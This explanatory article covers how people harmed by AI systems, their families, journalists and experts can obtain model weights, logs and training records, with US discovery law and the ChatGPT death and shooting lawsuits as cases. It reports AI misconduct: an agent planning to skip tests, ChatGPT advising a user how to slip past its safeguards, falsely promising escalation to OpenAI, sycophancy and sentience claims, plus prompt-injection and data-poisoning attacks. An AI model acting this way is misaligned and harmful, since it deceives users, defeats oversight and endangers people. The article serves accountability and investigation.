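# Access to AI evidence for people harmed by AI systems: model weights, logs and training records

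## What outside investigators ask for and how they can get it

Access to AI evidence concerns which records people harmed by an artificial intelligence system may see, and on what terms. The same question arises for the families, journalists and technical experts who look into a case. The records include the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine how the model responds. They also include logs, which record the system's inputs, outputs, times and actions as it runs. Training records consist of the data the model learned from and the documents on how its developer trained, tested and changed it. The company that built the system, or the company or public agency that runs it, holds nearly all of this evidence.

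A claimant, the person or family seeking a remedy, has to show what the system did and usually also why it did it. A court will want to know whether a careless design, a bad instruction or an outside attack caused the harm, and the answer is in the opponent's files. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed past and current disputes over automated systems and found that cases often settle or are dismissed because the decisive facts never leave the company's systems. The claimant even has to justify a request for evidence without having seen it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) gives an example from discrimination law, where a claimant may have to show that a less discriminatory model was possible and may well give up without the contested model, its data or an account of its training.

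Few known incidents end in redress. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection that draws mainly on news reports. Some form of remedy appeared in 15% of them and compensation in 6%. In 51%, the responsible party at least made a statement. The compensation figure is probably too low because private settlements rarely reach the news. The study did not test whether missing evidence explains the low rate of compensation.

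### The records an AI system leaves

Two papers list most of what an investigator could ask for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment account. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is for investigators who must defend their findings before a court or a regulator. The table combines their lists.

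| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints (copies from different stages of training) | Whether the model behaves the same way on the same input, and what changed inside it between versions |
| Training data, including feedback from human raters | Whether the model learned the behaviour from false, poisoned or lopsided material |
| Change records | What the developer altered shortly before the harm |
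| Version label and settings | Which model was running at the time, and with how much randomness in its answers |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every use) | Whether somebody had instructed the system to act this way |
| Conversation logs | What the user wrote, what the system answered, and when |
| Retrieved documents and web pages | Whether outside material misled or hijacked the system |
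| Reasoning traces (working text that a model produces before its answer) | Which false assumptions or plans preceded the harmful act |
| Tool-call traces | Which purchases, messages or other actions the system took or attempted |
| Safety flags | Whether the company's own filters caught the danger, and when |
| Internal test results | Whether the company knew of the fault before release |

Which of these matters most varies widely from case to case. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The month before, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all its own records but could offer only a hypothesis, that several changes that each looked beneficial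 may have caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues use both cases, and the second shows that training records may not reveal a clear cause.

Reasoning traces can be very revealing. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so an investigator should treat a trace as a lead to check against the logs.

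### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by how much of this material the investigator can reach. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. Grey-box access adds the logs and deployment settings: system prompts, the documents the system consulted and tool-call traces. White-box access adds the weights and training records. They then follow each level through the four stages of an investigation: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the result. In practice, access is often patchier. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system prompt.

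They illustrate the scheme with an invented case. A regulated financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant from an outside provider. The assistant has a system prompt, a store of reference documents, the customers' history and a tool that can execute transactions once certain policy checks have run. Over several weeks it steers customers toward a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning (a later round of training on a smaller set of data) or corrupted an entry in the document store. Hidden instructions may have reached the assistant through text it read (an attack known as prompt injection). A model update or a weak check on the transaction tool could also be the cause.

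The firm has grey-box access. It compares prompts, documents, tool traces and policy logs, and finds that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this a medium-confidence finding. The provider has white-box access. Its staff use training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples most influenced an output, and trace the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this a high-confidence finding. An outside regulator with black-box access builds a model that imitates the assistant. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the assistant's model or in its inputs, so its conclusion is low-confidence.

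Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these grades by judgement, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a body of real investigations. "High" also looks generous, because they describe the internal techniques as indicators that are often approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce, and in their example only people working for the provider can run them. The provider in that example reports a fault in its own training data, though its finding also clears its own policy checks. A company facing a damages claim has good reason to be less forthcoming.

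The client who lost money is not one of the three investigators. The client would start with an account statement and perhaps some saved messages, which is less evidence than the regulator has.

EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of black-box evidence. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the office assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described what had happened. Ezell and colleagues could infer from the advisories that the safeguards had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output. They would have needed the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change records for Microsoft's defences to find out why the assistant complied or whether the repair was adequate.

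### Which evidence vanishes first

Digital investigators have long worked by an order of volatility, a rule of thumb for collecting the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt it to AI systems, in nine layers from the most fleeting to the most durable:

1. The memory of the specialised chips that run the model. The next request may overwrite it, and recovery usually requires recording equipment that was in place beforehand.
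2. The full text in front of the model at the time, including the system prompt and retrieved documents. It usually disappears with the request unless the operator logs it.
3. Messages in transit between the system and its tools, which only a live network capture can catch.
4. The working memory of the host computer. Investigators can copy it in principle, though current tools handle AI software poorly.
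5. Logs of requests and responses. These are easy to copy if the operator kept them at all.
6. The store of reference documents, which shifts as staff add, remove or re-index material.
7. Saved tool-call traces and whatever memory an agent keeps between tasks.
8. Weights and checkpoints, stable for whoever holds them.
9. Training data and the history of how the developer used it.

The evidence that best explains a cause tends to last the longest, but it is hard to obtain because it stays with the developer. Evidence closest to the event is easier to reach, but it exists only if someone turned on recording before anything went wrong. It therefore makes sense for a claimant's lawyer to ask about logs and document stores first. A request for the weights can wait a little longer if the company agrees to keep the relevant version.

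That condition matters because providers update and retire models, sometimes without telling anyone. If an investigator puts the victim's last question to the same chatbot two months later and gets a harmless answer, there are several possible explanations. The provider may have changed the model, the answer may differ by chance because most chatbots' replies are partly random, or the earlier conversation, missing from the test, may have shaped the original response. The investigator cannot tell from outside which explanation is right, and a harmful answer would be nearly as hard to interpret. In the invented case, the regulator has saved transcripts and a version label, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

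Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. This is still a proposal, and until something like it exists, an outside investigator has to trust the provider about which model was running.

Ordinary retention schedules also make evidence harder to get. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an incident needs investigation, or when an agent does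 riskier work such as handling money. They accept that storage costs and users' privacy are reasons not to keep everything.

### Discovery, and the duty to keep evidence

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence. Federal trial courts all follow the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, last amended in 2025. State courts, where many injury and death suits begin, have their own versions. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the federal rules on discovery.

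Under Rule 26 a party may obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Material is relevant if it has a real connection to something the parties dispute. To decide whether a request is proportional, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources, the parties' relative access to the information, and whether the burden or expense of producing the evidence outweighs its likely benefit. Relative access should favour a claimant when the company holds all the information, but the size of a training set or log archive favours the company. A company that claims its electronic records are too burdensome or expensive to retrieve has to prove it, and the judge may still order production for good cause.

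Rule 34 also lets a party ask to inspect, copy, test or sample data in the other side's possession, or to enter its premises and test an operation there. A claimant could therefore ask to test an AI system as well as read about it, though the judge would still have to find the request proportionate. Each request must describe what it seeks with "reasonable particularity". This is one reason the inventory of records is useful, since a lawyer who has never heard of tool-call traces is unlikely to ask for them. If the developer is not a party to the suit, for example because the claimant sued only the agency that bought the software, the claimant needs a subpoena. Cen and colleagues note that non-parties have stronger protection against compelled access.

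Discovery can take longer than a company keeps its server logs. The parties normally have to confer before either may seek discovery. A claimant can deliver a Rule 34 request three weeks after serving the complaint, but it counts as served only at that conference, and the company then has 30 days to respond. A log deleted after 30 days would be gone before the response was due, even if the claimant sued on the day of the harm, unless the company had suspended deletion.

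Whether the company had to keep the records depends on the law of spoliation. Allman (2024), writing for the Sedona Conference, a legal research body, defines spoliation as the intentional, reckless or negligent destruction or alteration of evidence relevant to current or expected litigation, or the failure to preserve it. The duty to preserve evidence can thus arise before anyone files a suit. A letter that describes the incident and asks the company to keep the relevant records makes it harder for the company to argue later that it did not expect a lawsuit.

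The classic response to spoliation is an adverse inference, in which the judge permits or instructs the jury to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. This is now hard to get for electronic records because the current rule requires a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* recounts that several federal appeals courts used to accept negligence. Without proof of intent, a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side may order only what is necessary to cure that harm. Allman defends the requirement as a guard against overreaction to negligence. The defence has some force where routine deletion also protects millions of uninvolved users, but the claimant must still prove what the company intended when it let the logs lapse. The old law still applies to physical objects,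 so losing a damaged device could have different consequences from losing the data it had uploaded.

### Trade secrets, protective orders and sealing

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights, training methods and the make-up of a training set can all qualify. A claimant in a federal civil case may still be able to see them. Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can forbid disclosure or order that a trade secret "be revealed only in a specified way". A protective order of this second kind limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. For example, it might restrict a set of test results to the claimant's lawyers and one named expert.

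Sealing, by contrast, keeps a document filed in court out of the public record. *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* (Reagan, 2010), a guide for federal judges, explains that the public has no right to see material that the parties only exchange in discovery. Once a party files that material with a motion that could decide the case, the public and the press gain a qualified right of access. That right is much weaker if the material is only attached to a filing in a dispute over discovery.

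In most federal circuits, a judge therefore needs compelling reasons to seal such a filing, but only good cause to issue a protective order. Judges seem to be laxer in practice. Engstrom (2026), in *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure*, reports a Stanford-led review of more than 600 sealing orders. Only about half cited a legal standard, and most of those cited the wrong one, typically good cause. About 3% contained a specific factual finding, and more than half sealed entire filings. In one case, a trial judge let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but on appeal they tried to protect only one page.

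In 2019 the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy body, assured Congress that courts seal only the parts of a record that need it. These numbers are difficult to reconcile with that assurance. A judge who gives poor reasons for sealing may still be right to seal, so the review is better evidence of how courts explain secrecy than of how often they grant it wrongly. Still, a company's internal safety tests could stay hidden after a trial judge has relied on them, and few people outside the case would know to object.

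### What a victim, a family, a journalist and an expert can each use

Before filing a lawsuit, a victim can save the conversation, including its times and any version label on the screen, and send the preservation letter. Filing suit lets the victim seek evidence through discovery and ask for a remedy if evidence disappears. In limited circumstances, Rule 27 allows someone who expects to sue but cannot yet do so to obtain sworn testimony before filing. The petition must set out the facts the testimony would establish, so it suits a person who already knows roughly what happened.

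A family suing over a death can use the same tools to get evidence once state law recognises a relative or the estate as the proper claimant. The family usually starts with less information, because the only person who saw the system's answers has died.

Journalists cannot demand discovery in other people's lawsuits, but they can read the public file and ask to intervene, meaning to join a case for a limited purpose. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Motion to Intervene and for Unsealing* (2026), for example, asked a federal court in Washington in August to let the group into a suit against the FBI solely to request the release of certain documents. The suit does not involve AI, but the procedure is the same. Intervention sometimes reaches unfiled material too. Prison Legal News' *Court Orders Disclosure of Discovery Materials to Media* describes a suit against a state child welfare agency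 in which the court let newspapers challenge a blanket confidentiality order over discovery. The party that wanted secrecy then had to show good cause, and the involvement of a public body weighed in favour of disclosure.

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone, including victims, relatives, experts and reporters, request records that a public body holds, subject to exemptions, without filing a lawsuit. The federal Freedom of Information Act, which dates from 1966, covers federal agencies, and states have their own laws. Florida State University's *Freedom of Information and Public Records* lists the federal act's nine exemptions. A private developer's files can't be requested this way unless an agency has obtained copies, and even then the fourth exemption may block their release.

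That exemption protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person. Courts applying it have used two definitions of a trade secret, both given in the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*. The broad one covers any compilation of business information that gives an advantage over competitors who lack it. The narrower one requires a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device with a direct link to production. A list of training sources fits the broad definition more easily.

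The choice matters less than it once did, because confidential commercial information has its own protection. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that in 2019 the Supreme Court overturned more than forty years of precedent on what "confidential" means. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, information can now count as confidential without proof that its release would cause competitive harm. A supplier that sells a risk-scoring tool to an agency can therefore keep its documentation private more easily than before the ruling.

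An expert can file such requests too, but in litigation can see restricted material only through the party that hired them and under the terms of the protective order. An expert retained to testify must normally submit a signed report with every opinion, the facts and data behind it, the fee, and a list of other cases in which they testified during the previous four years. The other side may then question the expert under oath, but it generally cannot question one hired only to help prepare the case. A party can therefore have an expert examine the logs before deciding whether to use the findings. Either way, the claimant usually has to pay for the work, and Cen and colleagues list expertise, computing power and specialised software among the resources that AI companies have in abundance and their opponents lack.

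## Conversation records after a death: the ChatGPT lawsuits

Relatives who suspect that a chatbot played a part in a death usually look first for the conversation. Whether they can read it depends largely on whose account it was, as three sets of lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show. The user's parents brought the first, the estate of a woman whose son was the user brought the second, and the victims of a user's attack brought the third.

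### Who had the chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His father searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, more than 3,000 pages when printed. When the parents sued in San Francisco that August, their complaint quoted the chats at length. OpenAI relied on the same chats in its defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court in November that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. By OpenAI's count, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He had also told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so the public could not check either side's selection against the full record.

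In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut resident, and then himself. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the claimants' law firm, Edelson PC, calls her estate's suit the first to accuse OpenAI of causing a homicide. The firm alleges that ChatGPT validated and amplified Soelberg's paranoid delusions over months of conversation. Soelberg had posted videos of some of the chats online, so the estate could quote those. The estate's December 2025 complaint alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over the conversations from the last days before the deaths, when what ChatGPT told him about his mother would matter most.

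The third set of lawsuits followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. By November 2026 the company faced 41 lawsuits in federal court in California, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The claimants are survivors, victims' families, the province and the local school district.

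None of them had any claim to the shooter's account. On 21 September, the province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That same week, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that the article did not disclose its sources. The public therefore first read the chats through a leak, seven months after the shooting.

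| | Raine | Adams | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | The user's parents | The estate of the user's victim | Survivors, victims' families, the province and a school district |
| Chats available at the start | Over 3,000 pages from the son's phone | Extracts the son had posted online | None in public |
| What OpenAI did with the full record | Used it in its defence and filed it under seal | Withheld the last days, according to the complaint | Refused the province's request, then opposed publication |

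All three disputes are at an early stage. Edelson PC (2026) wrote in May that courts were still working through the threshold questions in the various AI cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported in October that many of the private suits in California's state courts had since joined a single coordinated proceeding.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI asked the federal court on 18 November to dismiss every suit. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. One claimant, whose wife died at the school, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California must act to protect people a patient threatens. The company replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. On a motion to dismiss, the court decides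 whether the claim could succeed if everything in the complaint were true. If the court grants the motion, the claimants will probably never see OpenAI's internal records on the account.

The parties have also disagreed about where the evidence is. In September OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, partly because a court there could more easily compel the many witnesses and records in the province. The individual claimants answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. Both points are fair. Police, school and medical records are in Canada, but the claimants' main accusation concerns a decision at OpenAI, and moving the case would take it farther from the people who made that decision.

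### Judge Corley's order of 3 December 2026

By the autumn, thousands of the shooter's messages were at issue in the California litigation. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep them sealed. She refused. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her reasons.

Corley applied the compelling-reasons standard, which in the western states comes from *Kamakana v. Honolulu*, a 2006 decision of the region's federal appeals court. The party that wants secrecy must give reasons, supported by specific facts, that outweigh the public's historic access to court records and the policies favouring disclosure. Embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits is not enough by itself. Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden".

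The first reason their request failed was that it covered everything. Corley called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already made many of the conversations public. Relying on that publicity is somewhat awkward, because it lets an anonymous leak weaken the case for confidentiality. But OpenAI would have had difficulty even without the leak, because a request to seal thousands of messages at once gives a judge no reason to seal any particular one.

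OpenAI also offered three more specific grounds:

- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) was still investigating the shooting. Corley observed that the RCMP had not asked for sealing and that the province, which had not asked either, opposed it.
- **British Columbia privacy law.** She found the company's "vague reference" to this law "unavailing". The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or institution in the province had asserted a privacy interest.
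- **The Stored Communications Act.** This US statute restricts what some providers may disclose of their users' communications. OpenAI had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT.

The privacy ruling is the easiest of these to question. The shooter and her mother are dead, and anyone else she mentioned may not have known that a San Francisco court was about to publish the chats. A month of silence is therefore weak evidence that such people do not mind. OpenAI could have met the objection by identifying specific passages about specific people, as the standard requires.

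Corley did allow some of the redactions the claimants proposed. The public will not see conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those conversations under seal. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge also withheld some names for safety reasons.

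Corley turned down another request from the claimants, to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The shooter had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, and the claimants allege that it answered her requests for violent sexualised fantasies. Corley wrote that how the chatbot responded to such a person is a central issue in the cases. She set 8 December as the release date for everything except the weapons passages, subject to her redactions.

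Other judges of the same court have been equally blunt about sealing requests. In a copyright case about AI training, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025) calls Meta's request to redact large parts of two briefs "preposterous". In another case, the court repeated that a party cannot justify sealing a document merely by showing that a protective order covers it.

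### What the parties see and what the public sees

The claimants had proposed detailed redactions, so they must have known what was in the chats before Corley ruled. The order therefore gave them little new evidence. It mainly benefits people outside the case, who have good reason to want the full text.

According to The Canadian Press, the September article in Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. A second article, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), relied on several unnamed sources. It reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute" and later gave her advice on making it work better. Follman said in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao,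 2026) that he was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

OpenAI says the claimants have quoted selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures come from a court filing of 7 December, which TechCrunch covered and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarised. The claimants' quotations and OpenAI's figures could both be accurate, but checking whether the refusals held requires the full log, not just each side's summary.

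A journalist has successfully intervened in this court before. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024) let Jacob Silverman, a technology journalist, join a case against Twitter solely to unseal a corporate disclosure statement, which is far less sensitive than a teenager's private conversations.

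The best argument for sealing the chats is that it protects other ChatGPT users. Lee points out that people confide in chatbots as they would in a diary or a therapist. Someone with suicidal thoughts may hold back if a court could publish the conversation after their death. That harm is serious, and it would matter more in a case like Raine, where the user harmed nobody else and the parents might want privacy themselves. But it gives OpenAI much less reason to keep the chats from claimants and their experts, who can read them under a protective order without making them public.

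### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids certain providers to disclose the contents of users' communications, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. In 2012 a magistrate judge in the same federal court applied the act to quash a subpoena to Facebook from the family of Sahar Daftary, who had died in a fall in Manchester, England. Her relatives doubted that she had killed herself and thought her account would reveal her state of mind. The judge left Facebook free to decide that the family could consent to disclosure on her behalf.

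The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public.

There is a reasonable argument that the Act covers ChatGPT. It defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of writing over a network, and the definition doesn't require a human at the other end. ChatGPT also processes and stores text for members of the public. If the Act didn't cover chatbots, users would lose its rules on what US police must obtain before a provider gives them the contents of messages, and would have to rely on the Constitution, other privacy laws and the company's own policy.

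The opposing argument is that a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, so the company is a party to the conversation, like a shop that receives an order through its website. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue did not become a provider of an electronic communication service by running a site where customers sent it their details. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and under this argument the recipient would be OpenAI.

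The Act protects material held by a remote computing service, the second category, only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. OpenAI trains its models on many consumers' chats unless they opt out, and its staff review some of the chats that its safety systems flag. The Tumbler Ridge suits arose because people at the company looked at a user's conversations.

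The case against coverage under the Act looks stronger for an ordinary conversation between one person and ChatGPT than for group chats, where people use the service to write to one another. Corley did not have to decide either question because she found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applied. Another company could still make a better argument that it does.

A win for OpenAI on this point would hurt people harmed by a user more than it would hurt a user's heirs. An heir may be able to consent in the dead user's place, but the families in Tumbler Ridge cannot consent for the person who shot their children. The Act also allows a provider to disclose messages when necessary to protect its own rights or property. A company could try to use that exception to quote the passages that help its defence while citing the Act to withhold the rest.

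### Who controls a dead user's account

Nearly every US state has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. Under the act, the personal representative has the right to request a dead person's data. This is either the executor named in a will or an administrator appointed by a court. Being the next of kin is not enough, though courts often appoint a parent or spouse.

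The model law ranks the sources of a user's instructions. A choice made through the service's own tool for this purpose, such as Google's setting for inactive accounts, comes first, followed by a will or similar document. The terms of service apply if the user left no instructions. To obtain the *contents* of electronic communications, the representative needs proof that the user consented, or a court order. The representative can obtain most other digital property unless the user objected or a court decides otherwise.

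Chat logs could fall under either rule, depending on whether the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. The model law treats something as the contents of a communication only if one of that Act's two kinds of provider holds it, so if ChatGPT is outside the Act, a dead user's chats come under the easier rule. If OpenAI's privacy argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases succeeded, it would therefore be harder for bereaved parents elsewhere to get their child's conversations from the company.

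OpenAI's terms state that users own what they type and what ChatGPT writes back, which helps an estate argue that the log is its property. The terms also forbid users to share their accounts. In its December 2025 coverage of the Adams suit, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had no published policy on what happens to a user's data after the user's death.

Edelson PC tells prospective clients that many families do not realise they can access a loved one's chat logs. This is advertising, but it fits what happened in Raine, where the parents needed only an unlocked phone. Relatives who can open the phone should export the conversations before they cancel a subscription or close the account, because OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. If the phone is locked, they have to rely on the model law and a probate court.

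The Adams estate cannot use that law to get Soelberg's chats, because it represents his victim. It needs either discovery or the cooperation of whoever represents his estate.

### Discovery into the family's life

Discovery also lets defendants request evidence from the families suing them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raine family for documents about any memorial service for Adam, including photographs, videos, eulogies and attendance lists. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

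OpenAI has a legitimate interest in Adam's life away from the chatbot. Its main defence concerns causation and relies on his statement that his suicidal thoughts began years earlier. Friends, teachers and doctors may know things he never typed. A jury that read only the chats could overestimate the chatbot's part in his death because that part was written down.

A list of mourners seems unnecessary for this. The family could name the people who knew Adam well in the last year of his life, and OpenAI could question them. A eulogy is a poor record of someone's state of mind. People who attended the service might reasonably fear a call from the company's lawyers, and another family that hears of this may decide not to sue.

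A protective order can shield the family too, for example by allowing only the lawyers and experts in the case to see medical records and photographs. But the company is still likely to ask a relative who sues over a death for therapy notes, school records and the contents of other devices, often before it has produced much of its own material.

### What a transcript can establish

Researchers have started to measure patterns in complete chat logs that a lawyer's selection of quotations can't demonstrate.

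Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined a ChatGPT log of about a million words in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He got the full text from Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could endanger the internet. Adler ran the log through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built and released to detect emotionally loaded behaviour in chats. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was special.

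This evidence is useful because it turns a general complaint about flattery into a measurement that another expert can repeat. It also indicates that OpenAI already had tools some months earlier that could detect the pattern, although it does not establish that the company was running them on live conversations. One man's chats are not enough to show how common such behaviour is.

In 2026, Moore, Mehta and colleagues published a larger study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, of conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came through a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. The researchers used 28 codes to classify the content of 391,562 messages. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of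 theirs. The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

That last result matters for litigation because it suggests that a company's short tests may miss what happens after several hundred messages. The long conversations may have led the chatbots to make these claims, or the claims may have kept users talking, and the study doesn't establish which. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of harm among ordinary users, and it had no comparison group of heavy users who were unharmed. A claimant's expert can use the study to show that a pattern in one log has appeared in others, but not to prove what caused a particular death.

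Both sides also cite counts from the chat logs. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to seek help in the same log, and some of those messages would themselves count as mentions of suicide. Neither total shows what ChatGPT wrote at the moments when a different answer might have mattered.

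The 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge log have a similar problem. They are good evidence that the safeguards were working much of the time. But a user can rephrase a refused request, so an expert would need to read the next few messages after each refusal to learn whether this user eventually got what she wanted. The claimants can also argue that 1,800 refusals to one person amounted to 1,800 warnings to OpenAI. OpenAI would probably answer that an automated refusal does not mean that any employee knew about her.

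The log also contains some evidence about changes in the product. The claimants say that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to obtain violent content. OpenAI disputes this and points to a message in which she complained about the newer updates. Before that message, she had received a string of "safe completions", replies limited to help that the model classifies as safe. Her complaint supports OpenAI's position, but it is only one user's impression. An expert could test the claim by running her prompts on the model versions from before and after the updates, which only OpenAI can supply.

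### What the transcript leaves out

A chatbot's statements in a chat log about its company's safety systems may be false. When Brooks began to realise that ChatGPT had misled him, it told him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Someone with only the transcript might conclude that OpenAI had received a warning and ignored it.

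The real flags and their confidence scores are in records other than the conversation a user sees. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. To prove what the company knew, a claimant needs the flag, the time the system raised it, the threshold for sending a chat to a human reviewer, and a record of whether anyone looked at the chat.

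In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's automated system had flagged extensive activity involving scenarios of gun violence, and that a group of employees debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The claimants allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that later complaints also allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team.

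No court has tested these allegations, and the shooter's chats can't prove or disprove them. The relevant evidence would be the reviewers' notes, the messages between staff and management, and the written threshold in force in June 2025. Records of how OpenAI handled other accounts that its reviewers considered equally alarming would also help. If the company regularly reported such users to the police, the lack of a report about this one would need more explanation. Some of the discussion may remain undisclosed because lawyers took part and the company can claim legal privilege.

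Conversation records may be incomplete if the person used more than one account. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, she opened a second account, which the company discovered only when the RCMP announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A request limited to one account would have missed everything she wrote in the other. Claimants should ask for records from every account the company can link to the person, and a description of how it searched for them.

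A user's chats don't show how the company decided to release the model either. The Raine and Adams complaints both allege that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model involved, into about a week to launch ahead of Google. If that is true, the proof is in test plans, results and internal objections from the spring of 2024, before the conversations at issue in either case. Chat logs can show that the model behaved badly, but these internal records bear on whether OpenAI had reason to expect it, which matters to a finding of negligence and to any award of punitive damages.

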